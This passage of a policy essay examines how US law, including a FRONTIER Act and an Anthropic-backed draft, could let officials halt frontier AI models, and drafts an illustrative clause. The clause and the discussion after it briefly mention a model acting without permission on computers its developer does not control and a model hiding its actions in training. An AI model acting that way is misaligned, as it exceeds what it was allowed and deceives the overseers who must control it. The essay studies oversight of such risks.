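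Developers can also change their thresholds. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer must publish its thresholds and check its models against them. If it makes a significant change, it has 30 days to publish a justification. The new Under Secretary for AI Security would set minimum requirements, which might prevent the worst changes. A crossed threshold is therefore a better reason to demand an outside assessment than to halt a model.

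### Orders on an evaluator's referral

An independent evaluator's role is closer to a grand jury's. Before making a referral required by the FRONTIER Act, a licensed evaluator must determine that the developer has failed to control the risk adequately, meaning that the model's expected benefits do not outweigh its catastrophic risk. The referral therefore involves weighing the model's benefits, a step the emergency trigger does not require.

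Under the bill, evaluators can lose their licence if a model they verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless they had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix. This gives them a reason to speak up, but the developer chooses and retains the evaluator, so evaluators also have a commercial reason to please the developer. The bill also protects evaluators from almost all lawsuits over a disaster, which makes losing the licence the main penalty for staying silent.

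Only developers that have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years would need such an evaluator. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who strongly supports the bill, notes that a research company could spend well over $10 billion before it had any revenue, so he would let either figure suffice. He would also let officials lower the bill's computing threshold, because better methods may produce equally capable models with less computing. Without these changes, a law that required a referral before any order would prevent officials from issuing orders on some dangerous models.

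Anthropic has lobbied for a draft bill that would have a judge decide whether to halt a model's release. According to Tom's Hardware, which cites Politico, an evaluator would report a danger within 72 hours, and the Commerce Department would take the evidence to a federal judge in Washington. This would make political misuse much harder, but it shares a weakness with consumer product law, since the government must win in court before it can act. The delay would matter little if the developer had to hold back the model in the meantime, but far more if the model were already in public use.

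### An illustrative clause

The following wording is illustrative. It comes from no bill, and it borrows from several of the older laws.

> (1) The Secretary may restrict the development, storage, internal use or release of a frontier model on adequate evidence that the activity, if it continues or begins within the next 60 days, may contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm itself may come later. (2) The Secretary must weigh the chance of the harm together with its size, and a small chance of a very large harm may be enough. (3) The evidence must include a written finding by a licensed evaluator whom the developer did not choose, or a record of the model acting without permission on computers that its developer did not control. Such an event counts even if it began in a test. (4) If a developer refuses an evaluator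 the access needed to test a model, the Secretary may, without finding any danger, forbid the model's release until the developer grants access. (5) An order may restrict no more than the danger requires and must name the result that will end it. It lapses after 45 days unless a judge extends it.

The 60 days apply to the dangerous activity rather than the harm that follows, much as pesticide law considers the use of a product even if the disease comes later. An official could therefore stop the release of the model that helps with pathogens even if an attack would take three years to prepare. The judge's role on day 45 is similar to the court's role under the air law, which required the government to sue to keep the Limetree Bay refinery under its order. The power to act when a developer refuses access addresses the problem in the DCPA case, where the manufacturer held the data that the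 EPA needed.

The clause would only partly cover the Hugging Face break-in. The record of the attack would count as evidence, but the Secretary would still have to show that continued testing might lead to harm on the scale described. The clause would not cover a model that merely hid its actions in training. If model weights were stolen, the Secretary could restrict the developer but not the thieves.

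A developer could also avoid the 60-day limit by planning a release for day 61, or by releasing a model without warning, so the clause would need a companion duty to notify officials of every release. The clause sets no minimum probability of harm, so a Secretary could cite a one-in-a-million chance. A fixed minimum would prevent that, but testers can't measure such probabilities well enough to apply one.

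The evaluator requirement is the main protection against misuse and also the part most likely to fail. There may be few qualified evaluators at first, which is presumably why the FRONTIER Act bill would require a yearly study of whether there are enough. If an official chose the evaluator instead of the developer, the official could pick one likely to agree. Random assignment from the licensed list would help if the list were long enough.

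The clause also allows the Secretary to issue an order but does not require it. An evaluator could send a well-documented warning and receive no answer, much as EPA's regional office declined to issue an order for Flint that headquarters had recommended. Congress could give the Secretary a deadline, say five days from a referral, to issue an order or publish reasons for refusing, though published reasons might reveal a weakness that attackers could use.
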